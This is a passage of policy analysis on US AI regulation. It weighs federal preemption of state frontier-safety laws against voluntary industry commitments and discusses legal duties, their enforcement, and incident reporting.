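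The industry argues for a single national rulebook partly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that most of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is very little evidence of what three laws on frontier safety cost. The group's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that states may define the same product differently, and that smaller firms are the least able to cope with that.

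The main argument for a legal duty is that it stops free riding, because every developer faces the same delay. A developer that would never volunteer alone might therefore sincerely support a law. A legal duty also avoids the antitrust risk of an agreement between competitors.

The voluntary system is also weak on accountability, since the accord has no penalties. Existing law helps only when a customer has been misled or a contract contains the promise. But a legal duty works only if its enforcer is willing to act. The FRONTIER Act would give most of its powers to the commerce secretary and the attorney general, both of whom answer to the president. Letting state attorneys general sue as well gives some protection if the federal government is unwilling to.

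Legislators can make some parts of the voluntary system compulsory before others. The arguments about speed and competition apply mostly to delaying a release, and hardly at all to a 72-hour report on a break-in. A duty to report incidents would also place very little burden on a careful developer in a year when nothing went wrong. Reporting is the part that all these proposals would turn into law, except the American AI Security Act as described so far.
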